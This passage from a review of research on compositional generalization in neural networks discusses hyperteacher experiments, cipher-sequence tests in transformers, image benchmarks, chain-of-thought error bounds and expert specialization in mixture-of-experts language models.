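The simplest description is the list of module strengths. The researchers also tried mixing this list with a fixed random rotation, writing it as an instruction in words, and scrambling it with a fixed nonlinear network that loses no information. Another description, "interval shuffle", cuts the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and rearranges them, so two similar strengths can end up far apart. The last description gives examples of the task's inputs and outputs, without mentioning modules.

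The table shows the results for 16 modules and up to three parts per task. The two "parts decoded" columns give the $R^2$ of a linear decoder, which estimates each module's strength as a weighted sum of the numbers available to it. A negative value means the decoder did worse than always guessing the average. The last column comes from the grid world in which an agent's preferences are mixtures of basic patterns, also with 16 patterns and up to three per task.

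| Description | Parts decoded from the description | Parts decoded from the third hidden layer | $R^2$ on held-out tasks | Accuracy on held-out preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 92% |
| Rotated list | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 92% |
| Words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 92% |
| Nonlinear scrambling | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Interval shuffle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 84% |
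| Examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 | not tested |

Some of the nonlinear descriptions needed larger networks, but all six worked well on the hyperteacher. On the preference tasks, the two nonlinear descriptions lowered performance by 8 to 10 points. The researchers couldn't try examples on these tasks because the input would have been too long.

Redhardt and colleagues conclude too broadly that any description is enough if it preserves the information about the parts. Numbering the combinations at random also preserves this information, but a network that has learned tasks 1 to 400 cannot determine from the number 401 what that task requires. The six descriptions all depend on the parts in a way that a network can learn from the training tasks.

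### Why a general solution needs fewer neurons

Redhardt and colleagues prove that a multilayer perceptron can approximate any hyperteacher to within an error of $\epsilon$ with a number of neurons on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\epsilon}} + M.$$

The proof constructs such a network, which works in three steps:

1. It computes each weight of the hyperteacher's small network by adding up the modules' weights, multiplied by their strengths. A layer can do this directly because the result is a weighted sum of the numbers in the description.
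2. It multiplies each of these weights by the corresponding input. ReLU units can't multiply two numbers exactly, so the network uses the identity $wx = \frac{(w+x)^2 - (w-x)^2}{4}$ and approximates the squares with straight segments.
3. It adds up the products, applies ReLU and then applies the output weights that all tasks share.

With $n$ segments between 0 and 1, the error in a square is at most $1/(4n^2)$. An error of 0.0001 takes 50 segments, and an error 100 times smaller takes 500, which explains the term $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The small network has 256 connections between its inputs and hidden units. The number of multiplications depends only on the size of this network, not on the number of modules or combinations.

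Doubling the number of modules therefore at most roughly doubles the number of neurons. But going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of six-module combinations from 8,008 to 906,192, so a network that memorized each combination separately would need about 113 times the capacity. If training favours simple solutions, this growing difference should make the general solution more likely in larger families, which is consistent with the experiments.

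But the theorem shows only that a compact general solution exists. Redhardt and colleagues note that it is an open question whether gradient descent is guaranteed to find it. The theorem also assumes that the network receives the strengths themselves. If it received a nonlinear description of them instead, it would have to recover the strengths first.

Training may not find a small solution even when one exists. If the training tasks split the modules into two unconnected groups, different hyperteachers can give the same outputs on every training task but different outputs on the rest. The theorem guarantees a small network for each of these hyperteachers, so preferring simple solutions wouldn't identify the right one.

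### Rare parts

As expected, the perceptrons generalized worse when training left out a module or split the modules into unconnected groups. Making a few modules so common that every training task included at least one of them did no harm. But performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, most of them appearing in only one training task each.

The training set with rare modules still had both compositional and connected support, so these two conditions aren't enough for an ordinary network. The network can easily memorize a single task as an exception. If the robot arm encounters cups only in "push the cup slowly", it can learn that one movement without learning anything general about cups. A high average number of combinations per part therefore doesn't help with a part that appears in only one combination.

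### Decoding the parts from hidden activity

In networks that generalized, a linear decoder could estimate the module strengths from hidden activity, even when it couldn't estimate them from the description. Across networks of different sizes, the decoder's $R^2$ accounted for 84% to 93% of the variation in performance on held-out tasks, depending on the description. When the description was a plain list of the strengths, they were trivial to decode from the input. Networks that generalized poorly had still lost this information in their deeper layers, so listing the strengths separately at the input is not enough for a network to generalize.

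Redhardt and colleagues found an even closer relationship, of 94% to 100%, when they varied the share of tasks held out. Part of that may come from the measure, because the decoder learns from the training tasks and is scored on the held-out ones. It therefore also has to generalize to new combinations, and it has fewer to learn from when more are held out. This second problem doesn't affect the comparison across network sizes.

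They also prove that the parts must be recoverable if a model gets nearly everything right. For example, if a model is right more than 99% of the time and any two tasks differ on more than 20% of inputs, some decoder can identify at least 90% of the tasks. But the proof is about decoding from the description, not from hidden activity, and it doesn't limit how complicated the decoder can be. The evidence that the networks represent the parts linearly comes from experiments.

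### Failures of image generators

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether this relationship holds for larger models, using four image generators, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They used 27 families of prompts. One family combined an animal, a food for its eyes and an item of clothing, such as a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. They had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identify the parts in each image, and counted an image as a success only if all of them matched the prompt.

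The researchers trained linear decoders on activity inside each generator. They avoided layers that receive the prompt directly, because the parts would be easy to decode there whether or not the image was right. Families with more decodable parts also had more successful images. Decodability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between families, depending on the generator.

This doesn't show that poor internal representations caused the failures. A prompt for exactly thirteen tomatoes may be hard to draw and hard to decode for the same reason. The families also differ in how many options a decoder has, such as 20 numbers in one and 10 colours in another. The decoders were tested on combinations left out of their training data, but nobody checked which combinations were in the generators' training data.

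### Why earlier monolithic learners did worse

An earlier study by Schug and colleagues, which shares authors with Redhardt's, concluded that modular architectures generalize on hyperteacher tasks and monolithic ones do not. This conflicts with Redhardt's result less than it seems to, because the earlier study's monolithic learners, ANIL and MAML, performed poorly even on familiar combinations.

The type of network may explain part of this. ANIL represents every task as a weighted sum of the same features. The hyperteacher mixes weights before it applies ReLU, so its features change from task to task. A perceptron that receives the task description can compute different features for different descriptions. The network in the theorem is in effect a hypernetwork inside an ordinary network, since it computes weights and then applies them to the input. MAML can change its features too, but only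 by gradient descent on each new task.

ANIL and MAML also had to infer each task from examples, while most of the perceptrons received a description. Perceptrons that received only examples still reached an $R^2$ of 0.97, so inferring a task from examples isn't an obstacle in itself. But unlike ANIL and MAML, these perceptrons took the examples as input and had learned during training how to interpret them, without changing any weights for a new task. Neither study gave ANIL or MAML a description.

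The perceptrons also had far more data, with up to 32 modules and unlimited examples. Redhardt and colleagues tested how the number of combinations affects perceptrons and transformers, but there is little evidence about how it affects ANIL and MAML. In the earlier experiments, raising the number of possible sets of modules from 10 to 162 left ANIL's accuracy on new sets almost unchanged and improved MAML's somewhat. Neither study trained all these learners on the same tasks with the same data. The studies also used different versions of the hyperteacher and different scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

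The studies also seem to conflict on size, since too much capacity could harm the student networks of Schug and colleagues. One likely reason is that their student sets its own coefficients for each task, so it can use spare modules to store tasks separately. A perceptron receives a fixed description and has to process all descriptions with the same weights, so extra units don't let it store tasks separately in this way. Graded strengths may also have helped, as continuous ones did in the earlier study. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

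### Whether decodable parts are modules

A linear decoder can show that hidden activity contains information about the parts, but not that different weights handle different parts. Lepori and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires a network to solve its subroutines in a modular way. Redhardt and colleagues didn't test for this.

The network in their theorem would partly meet that standard. If the description is a list of strengths, all of module 3's weights are on the connections from the third number in the list. Cutting those connections would remove module 3 and leave the others intact, but the modules would share all later layers. Trained networks may or may not work this way, which could be tested with masks like those of Csordás and colleagues. The tasks should be well suited to reuse because they all have the same inputs and outputs.

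For transformers, the line between modular and monolithic is less clear to begin with. A transformer has several attention "heads", each with its own weight matrices. If head $h$ links one position to another with strength $a_h$, the heads together apply

$$\Big(\sum_h a_h W_h\Big)\, x$$

to the information $x$ that moves between them. This is the same kind of mixture that a linear hypernetwork uses, with heads in place of modules. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that these strengths predict which subtasks a transformer performs on unseen combinations. It also found that more data and larger models let transformers generalize to new combinations in puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. A transformer's success is therefore not clear evidence that modular structure is unnecessary, even if nobody designed its heads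 to handle particular parts of a task.

### Variety and volume in images

The perceptrons always received the task description separately from the input, but a network given a picture has to find the parts itself. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its shape and colour. Each property had $n$ values, and training paired each value with only $k$ values of the other property.

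With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs but often failed on new ones. Accuracy fell by around 78% for recognizing coloured digits, but by only 3% for judging the orientation of artificial shapes. These figures are favourable to the networks, because the researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the test itself.

With four times as many images of the same pairs, accuracy on new pairs was still 60% to 80% lower. But that test was very hard because each value had only one partner, so a network could work out both properties from colour alone, no matter how many images it saw. More variety did help, either through more values or more partners for each value.

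Uselis and colleagues also found that being able to decode both properties from a network doesn't guarantee that it will generalize to new pairs. When training covered 25% to 75% of the pairs, a linear decoder could identify both properties perfectly, but the networks got only 60% to 80% of new pairs right. This decoder had trained on all the pairs, so it could succeed even if the network represented red differently in squares and circles. The decoders for the perceptrons had trained only on familiar combinations, so their success is better evidence that a network represents a part in the same way wherever it occurs.

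The networks represented an image approximately as a sum of one vector per property only when training covered more than 75% of the pairs. Accuracy on new pairs then exceeded 90% on most of the datasets, but fewer than a quarter of the pairs were new. If a network already had perfectly additive features, pairing each value with two values of the other property would be enough to train a classifier for every pair, as long as the training pairs also linked all the values, directly or through other values. With ten values per property, that is 20 pairs out of 100.

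Pretraining on large collections of images helped but didn't remove the need for variety. CLIP was best at tasks involving colour and DINOv2 at those involving shape. Both did better on new pairs when a classifier was trained on more of the possible pairs. Even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, many plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occur rarely or never.

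Designed modules may help most where the data can't include this variety. Redhardt and colleagues accept that architecture affects how much data a network needs. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, modular networks did clearly better than fully connected networks and networks with a narrow middle layer on the part of a bell-shaped function left out of training.

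## Tests that separate recombination from shortcuts

A network can get an unseen combination right without recombining anything, and it can fail because training left out something it needed. The choice of held-out combinations determines which of these a test detects. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found that small transformers scored from 0% to nearly 100% on unseen combinations, depending on that choice and on which parts the tasks combined.

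Each of their tasks applies a series of functions to a string of letters. In their "diverse" dataset, there are six functions:

- sort puts the letters in alphabetical order
- filter keeps only the vowels
- mode keeps only the most frequent letter
- shift moves each letter one place along the alphabet
- concatenate adds a second string to the end
- union does the same but drops repeated letters

The transformer receives the names of the functions, in order, and then the string. "Direct" models train only on the final result, while "step-by-step" models also train on the string that each function produces. The test uses sequences of functions absent from training.

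### Different sequences, same function

Suppose the sequence is filter, mode, sort. For "banana", filter gives "aaa", mode gives "a", and sort changes nothing. The sequence mode, sort, filter also gives "a". The two sequences give the same result whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, but for "pepper" the first gives "e" and the second gives an empty string.

Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences $F$ and $F'$ composition equivalent on a set of inputs if $F(x) = F'(x)$ for every input $x$ in the set. A network that has learned one of them can get the other right by treating it as a new name for a function it already knows. If $A$ is the set of training sequences, $B$ the set of test sequences and $[F]$ the class of sequences equivalent to $F$, the degree of sharing is

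$$\delta = \frac{\big|\{F_B \in B : [F_B] = [F_A] \text{ for some } F_A \in A\}\big|}{|B|},$$

or the share of test sequences that have an equivalent in training.

As a control, the researchers built a "uniform" dataset from six random substitution ciphers, each of which replaces every letter with another. They compared all the sequences on 1,000 strings and found no two that computed the same function. The training set contained 24 of the 30 possible sequences of two different ciphers. Direct models learned those 24 but got 0% on the other six. They also got 0% on unseen sequences of all six ciphers, where training covered 576 of the 720 possible orders.

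The training data contained enough information to work out the answers. If the held-out sequence is cipher $A$ followed by cipher $D$, then

$$D \circ A = (D \circ B) \circ (C \circ B)^{-1} \circ (C \circ A),$$

where $C \circ A$ means $A$ followed by $C$. With 24 of the 30 sequences in training, there are almost always two ciphers $B$ and $C$ for which the network has seen all three sequences on the right. This is the same reasoning that recovers a robot arm's unseen tasks from sums. The direct models had the data they needed but didn't learn the ciphers as reusable parts.

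Adding a seventh function that does nothing made the same kind of model nearly perfect. Six ciphers and one idle function can be ordered in 5,040 ways, which form groups of seven equivalent sequences that differ only in the position of the idle function. After a random 80/20 split, a typical test sequence has about five of its six equivalents in training. The models needed to see four or five members of a group before they could handle the rest, so they don't seem to have learned the simple rule that the idle function can be ignored.

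### How much agreement counts

Sequences in the diverse dataset often agree on only some inputs, so the researchers had to decide how much agreement makes two sequences equivalent. They linked any two sequences whose outputs matched on more than 1% of inputs and treated each linked group as a class. They then divided the classes between training and testing, and moved some members of the test classes into training so that the two sets shared more classes. The table shows direct models' accuracy on unseen sequences under this definition and four stricter ones.

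| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy, no shared classes | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The 84% in the last row doesn't necessarily show generalization to new functions, because a test sequence in that row can still match a training sequence on up to 95% of inputs. A model that only copied the output of the most similar training sequence could score up to about the threshold, and the accuracy without sharing is below the threshold in every row except the first.

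Sharing a class isn't enough for success either. In another run with the 1% threshold, accuracy was 0.4% when no test sequences shared a class, 10% when half did and 78% when all did. If sharing were all that mattered, accuracy would have been about 39% when half did. Some classes have only four to six members, which may leave too few of them in the training set.

The cipher results are cleaner evidence than the results on the diverse dataset, because the ciphers were split at random and the networks still failed on the held-out ones. In the diverse dataset, sequences in the same class tend to end with the same functions, so holding out a class also removes most examples of certain endings.

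Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons succeeded on hyperteacher tasks, so Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct models fail on sequences that compute new functions is too broad for ordinary networks. Different sums of random weight matrices almost never compute the same function, so the perceptrons' success is unlikely to come from new combinations matching functions seen in training. The results may differ because the hyperteacher's parts act in parallel, whereas each cipher acts on the output of the previous one. A direct transformer would have to store the same cipher in several layers to apply it at different stages, much as it needs a second multiplier to compute $a \times b \times c$.

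*The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes a similar limit for inputs within a single task. If two fragments have always led to the same output in the same contexts, a pattern-matching learner can swap one for the other. It can reliably handle only inputs it can reach from its training examples through such swaps.

### Positions and neighbours

Even without equivalent sequences, a test can be unfair if a function appears in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For sequences of length $k$, their two measures of module coverage are

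$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big), \qquad D_{\text{pair}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T,T')\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T,T')\big),$$

where $T_j$ is the function in position $j$ and $(T, T')$ is a pair of neighbouring functions. If sort comes first in 90% of training sequences and shift in the other 10%, and the test reverses these shares, the divergence for the first position is 1.76. It becomes infinite if a test sequence puts a function where training never did. Compositional and connected support are either present or absent, whereas these measures show how thin the coverage is.

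The researchers varied the shift by favouring half of the functions at each position in training and the other half in testing. At the strongest setting, a favoured function had 220 times the weight of one from the other half. Accuracy fell steadily as $D_{\text{pos}}$ rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. Part of the drop came from reduced variety, since biased sampling cut the number of distinct sequences from 360 to as few as 50. On the diverse dataset, accuracy was still significantly lower than for models trained on equally few sequences without the bias, though the gap was smaller. Unfamiliar pairs reduced accuracy less on the cipher dataset, unless they were missing from training altogether.

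An and Du likewise found that accuracy on new commands dropped sharply once training coverage was too low, while network depth made little difference.

### Several solutions to one programming problem

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it to predict what a program will output, using LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes different people's solutions to the same problems. They chose nine problems with six solutions each. They varied how many of these problems were represented in the fine-tuning data (none, five or all nine), using four solutions to each one included, and tested the model on solutions it had not seen.

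Accuracy rose substantially when fine-tuning included other solutions to the same problem, and only minimally when it didn't. Replacing function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just recognizing names. Accuracy on a few problems improved even when fine-tuning included no other solutions to them.

This is weaker evidence than the string experiments, because the solutions sometimes use different libraries and nobody controlled which operations appeared in which combinations. The result does show that an unseen program can solve a problem the model has already seen, so a high score on unseen programs may be weak evidence of how well the model handles unseen problems.

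### How close the nearest training image is

Image tests have a similar weakness. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes it with a "similarity index" $c$, the smallest number of properties that a test image may share with its closest training image.

Suppose images vary in size, shape and colour. If the training set leaves out only small blue cubes, it still includes small cubes in other colours, blue cubes in other sizes and small blue objects of other shapes. Every test image shares two properties with some training image, so $c = 2$. A network that recognizes "small cube" as a single unit can pass this test. If the training set has no small cubes, no blue cubes and no small blue objects, then $c = 1$ and the network has to recognize all three properties separately.

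Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks on six image datasets. Accuracy on new combinations generally fell as $c$ fell. On two of the datasets, most networks were nearly perfect when $c$ was 2 or more but did poorly when it was 1. Training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't help. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, generally did worse than networks trained from scratch. However, the larger pretrained models tested by Uselis and colleagues had an advantage.

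### What separate networks add, and what they cost

Using a complete network for each property raised accuracy at $c = 1$ by an average of 21 points over ConvNeXt, the best ordinary design. But this multiplies the number of parameters by the number of properties, so Camposampiero and colleagues tried a smaller version in which the properties share every layer except the first and the final classifier.

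The table compares the three designs on four of the datasets. All three designs use ResNet-18, a standard image network. An answer counts as correct only if every property is right.

| | One network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robotic finger (MPI3D) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Puzzle shapes (I-RAVEN) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Car models (Cars3D) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
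| Rendered scenes (CLEVR) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra parameters | none | 6–16% | 300–600% |

Separate first layers raised accuracy by an average of 23 points across all six datasets. They add so few parameters that extra capacity can't explain much of the gain.

The designer still has to know which properties exist and label each one in the training images, and even then the structure doesn't guarantee that the network will separate them. Camposampiero and colleagues prove that errors about colour never change the first layer for shape. But that layer receives the whole image, so it can learn to use colour as evidence of shape, as the shape modules of D'Amario and colleagues apparently did. That may be one reason even completely separate networks got between a quarter and a half of these test images wrong.

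### Rereading earlier claims

These tests raise questions about results on both sides of the debate over modularity. In Bahdanau and colleagues' task with pairs of characters, some test questions repeat a training question in other words, since "Is A left of F?" always has the same answer as "Is F right of A?" With one partner per character, this is true of at most 144 of the 4,896 test questions (3%), too few to explain the near-perfect score of the tree-structured module networks. With 18 partners, about half of the test questions have an equivalent in training, so part of the improvement in generic models may not reflect recombination.

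In the maze experiment of Schug and colleagues, nearly every test goal shared three of its four features with a training goal, so a network could do well even if it had merged some of the features.

Failures can also be misinterpreted. The SCAN test on "jump" has about as large a coverage shift as possible, because training never combines that word with others. An ordinary network's failure on this test shows that it needs more varied data than a person would, but not that it can't recombine words it has seen in several contexts.

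Pruthi and colleagues tested only transformers, so their results don't show whether networks with designed modules would have handled the ciphers better.

### Writing out the steps

Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the unseen cipher sequences that direct models got completely wrong. Once a model has written the result of the first cipher, that string becomes part of its input, and the model only has to apply the next cipher, which it was trained to do many times. Writing every intermediate result in the same form therefore does some of the routing that Csordás and colleagues thought ordinary networks had trouble learning. A cipher also turns random letters into other random letters, so the next cipher always gets a familiar kind of input. The modules in Bahdanau and colleagues' chains had no such common format.

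Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse a model that has trained only on single steps and then has to carry out a long series of them. The basic argument is that the final answer can be wrong only if some step was wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error when the earlier steps are right, the answer is wrong at most 6% of the time after six steps and 20% after twenty. In terms of the training loss, their bound is

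$$R_{\text{final}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$, $T$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) written per step and $B$ is the largest possible loss per token. They also construct a task where the error really does grow in proportion to the sum, so no general argument from the individual steps can do much better.

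The bound assumes that each step in the new task resembles the steps in training. If it doesn't, the bound gains an extra term for every step, which is the theoretical counterpart of a shift in module coverage. The model's written output must also contain everything needed for the next step. For example, if the model leaves out the carried digit when writing out an addition, it can't continue correctly.

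So written steps can provide a decomposition that the architecture lacks. But whoever produced the training examples has already divided the task, as with the written solutions that Danhofer and colleagues discuss.

A model can also write steps without relying on them. On the diverse dataset, the step-by-step models often gave the right final string after wrong intermediate ones. This didn't happen with the ciphers, which had no shortcut through an equivalent sequence. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out a related problem with rewarding only final answers in training. A later step can compensate for an earlier mistake, so a correct answer doesn't show which steps were right.

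Large language models can sometimes combine two facts they know without writing out the steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested this with two-step questions, such as the birth year of a book's author. The smallest Llama 3 model failed on 72% of the questions for which it knew both facts, and the largest failed on 39%. Models trained to reason in writing failed less often than comparable models without that training (18% against 49% for two OpenAI models, and 31% against 41% for two DeepSeek models).

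Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a small Llama model when it answered correctly. When it had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, they could usually detect the English opposite before the answer. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result was detectable, so a correct answer to a two-part question isn't good evidence that the model combined two parts.

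### Practice at joining parts

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* examines what training a model needs to combine familiar steps in new ways. It proves that locally learned rules will fit together in a new problem if training included every local combination of parts that the problem requires. The paper calls a training example that shows one of these combinations a "local witness". Seeing each part somewhere in training isn't enough, because two parts may never have appeared together at the point where the new problem joins them. The problem as a whole can still be new, since its local combinations may come from different training examples.

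The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, 24 string functions and 10 ways of passing intermediate results from one function to another. The model first learned from correct written solutions to problems with three functions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the right final string, without checking the steps. The test used unseen combinations of four functions.

After the first stage, the model got 4.8% of these problems right. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and the same amount of training on combinations of three functions raised it to 42.6%. The researchers also removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning data. Putting them back as single functions helped little with longer problems, but putting them back inside combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. The same was true for a way of passing results between functions.

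These results fit the theorem but don't test its exact condition. Training on three-function problems also exposes a model to longer solutions, which could help it with four-function problems whether or not the training data connected the right functions. A sharper test would keep solution length the same and remove only particular connections between functions. The theorem shows that its condition is sufficient for recombination, but doesn't prove that it is necessary.

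The choice of test also affected how clearly a gap in the first stage of training showed up in the scores. In one comparison, the written solutions used in that stage either covered all the functions or left out four, while reinforcement learning always used all of them. On three-function combinations from training, the final model scored 98% with full coverage in the first stage and 96% with four functions missing. On new combinations of the same length, the scores were 55% and 36%.

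## Mixture-of-experts language models

Most of the modular networks described so far were built for experiments. The most widely used form of imposed modularity is the mixture-of-experts language model, whose main purpose is to save computation. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all use this design. Training usually determines what each expert does.

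### A few experts for each token

After the attention step, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network that processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many parallel ones, the experts. For a token $x$, the router computes a score $s_i$ for each expert. Top-$k$ routing keeps only the set $\mathcal{K}$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and the output is

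$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do no computation for this token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, so the routing of a token can differ from layer to layer.

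A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. One model discussed below has 14 billion parameters, but only about 1 billion are active because it runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer.

### What load balancing balances

Most of these models train with a load-balancing penalty,

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. Besides countering collapse, the penalty saves time, because the experts often sit on different processors and one overloaded expert holds up the rest. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these aims can conflict, since the hardware works best with an even load while the model may need an uneven one.

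Whether the penalty discourages specialization depends on which tokens it averages over. Suppose a router sends each of four equally common subjects to a different one of four experts with probability 1. Over a batch that mixes the subjects equally, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4, so $L = 1$, the same as for a router that spreads every subject evenly across the experts. Over a batch that contains only one subject, such as computer code, one expert processes every token and $L = 4$, the maximum.

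*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that most open-source training software computed the penalty in the second way, using "micro-batches" of a few sequences that often came from a single subject. Qiu and colleagues instead pooled the counts across the whole training batch. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from 48.1% to 54.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 60.0% to 60.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Some experts also developed clear preferences for particular subjects, which hardly happened with micro-batches.

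Pooling also bases the counts on more tokens, which could help just by making the counts less noisy. To test this, the researchers computed the penalty from a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041 with this sample, compared with 8.038 with full pooling and 8.167 with micro-batches, so nearly all of the gain came from the variety of the tokens rather than their number. The compared models have the same experts, parameters and training data, so size can't explain the gain. Specialization by subject may not explain it either, because a looser constraint could help the router in other ways.

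DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses another method, which adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score and no extra term to the training loss (*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, 2026). The bias is lowered for overloaded experts and raised for neglected ones. This method also worked better with the whole batch than with micro-batches when Qiu and colleagues tried it, with a perplexity of 8.08 rather than 8.52. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) credits whole-batch balancing and bias adjustment with making newer models more specialized by subject, which may be one reason that studies of older models found so little specialization.

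### Words, subjects or operations

Even for recent models, researchers disagree about what experts specialize in. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by how a standard model routed them. The groups corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were spread across many groups. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) compared the experts that three models used in different subjects. The average overlap was about 0.87 (1 means identical sets), which the paper attributes to a "standing committee" of experts that does much of the computation in every subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routers assign tokens according to the geometry of the model's internal states, which need not match human categories.

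Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, conclude that experts perform narrow operations. They collected the passages in which each expert contributed most to the model's internal state and had another language model describe the expert's role. One expert in OLMoE, an open model, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another continues chemical names such as "glutamine". For most experts, the description was good enough to pick out other passages in which the expert was active.

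They also wrote new prompts for 30 of OLMoE's experts. An expert was usually among the eight that did most to promote the expected word on the prompts written for it. The router left it out 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts. The 80% figure is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, and an expert chosen at random would be left out for 87.5% of tokens.

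The clearest measurements of subject specialization come from individual neurons inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in six open models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight. For each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

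The overlap in neurons between two samples was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if the same number of neurons had been picked at random from each expert, so samples don't share neurons merely because they use the same experts. The difference between subjects also largely persisted for tokens that occur in every subject, so vocabulary doesn't fully explain it.

The neurons specific to one kind of text were spread unevenly over experts that also served other kinds. On average, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of these neurons, and the router favoured those experts for that kind of text. An expert can therefore be useful for a subject without being devoted to it. Consistent with this, *RouterInterp* (2026) concludes that each expert covers very narrow topics scattered across different subjects. In the terms used for small networks, these models are specialized but don't have one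 module per subject.

Experts divide up languages in a more orderly way. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found language-specific experts mostly in the early and late layers, while different languages shared experts in the middle. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. The experts for mathematics and medicine were entirely separate from those for particular languages. Like the separate modules for Guaraní and for parsing, this is roughly the arrangement that would let a model apply a skill learned in one language to another. Steering the router towards the experts it used for English improved results in other languages, but only under certain conditions. This suggests that the shared experts can help with other languages, but the router doesn't always select them when they would help.

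### Matching computation or size

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, can match a mixture of experts in active parameters or in total parameters, but not both. Any comparison between the two therefore gives one of them an advantage unrelated to modularity.

A mixture-of-experts model has many more total parameters than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. After training on 130 billion tokens, the standard mixture of Wang and colleagues scored 37.5% on MMLU and a dense model 33.0%, but the mixture had about 14 times as many parameters. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) criticizes comparisons of this kind and shows that a carefully designed mixture can outperform a dense model even with equal total parameters and equal training computation. This removes the mixture's size advantage, but it can still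 process more tokens with the same total computation because it needs less computation per token.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared mixture-of-experts and dense models on recall and reasoning. In the recall task, a model memorized a phone book and then gave the number for a name. Mixtures stored about as many entries as dense models with the same total number of parameters, even when the mixtures ran only 2 of their 64 experts. In the reasoning task, the model had to find the shortest path between two points in a new graph of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

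Larger models trained on ordinary text or mathematics gave similar results. Mixtures matched dense models of the same total size on factual questions but did worse on commonsense and mathematics. They also had a larger performance gap between mathematics problems from their training data and new ones, which suggests that they memorized more.

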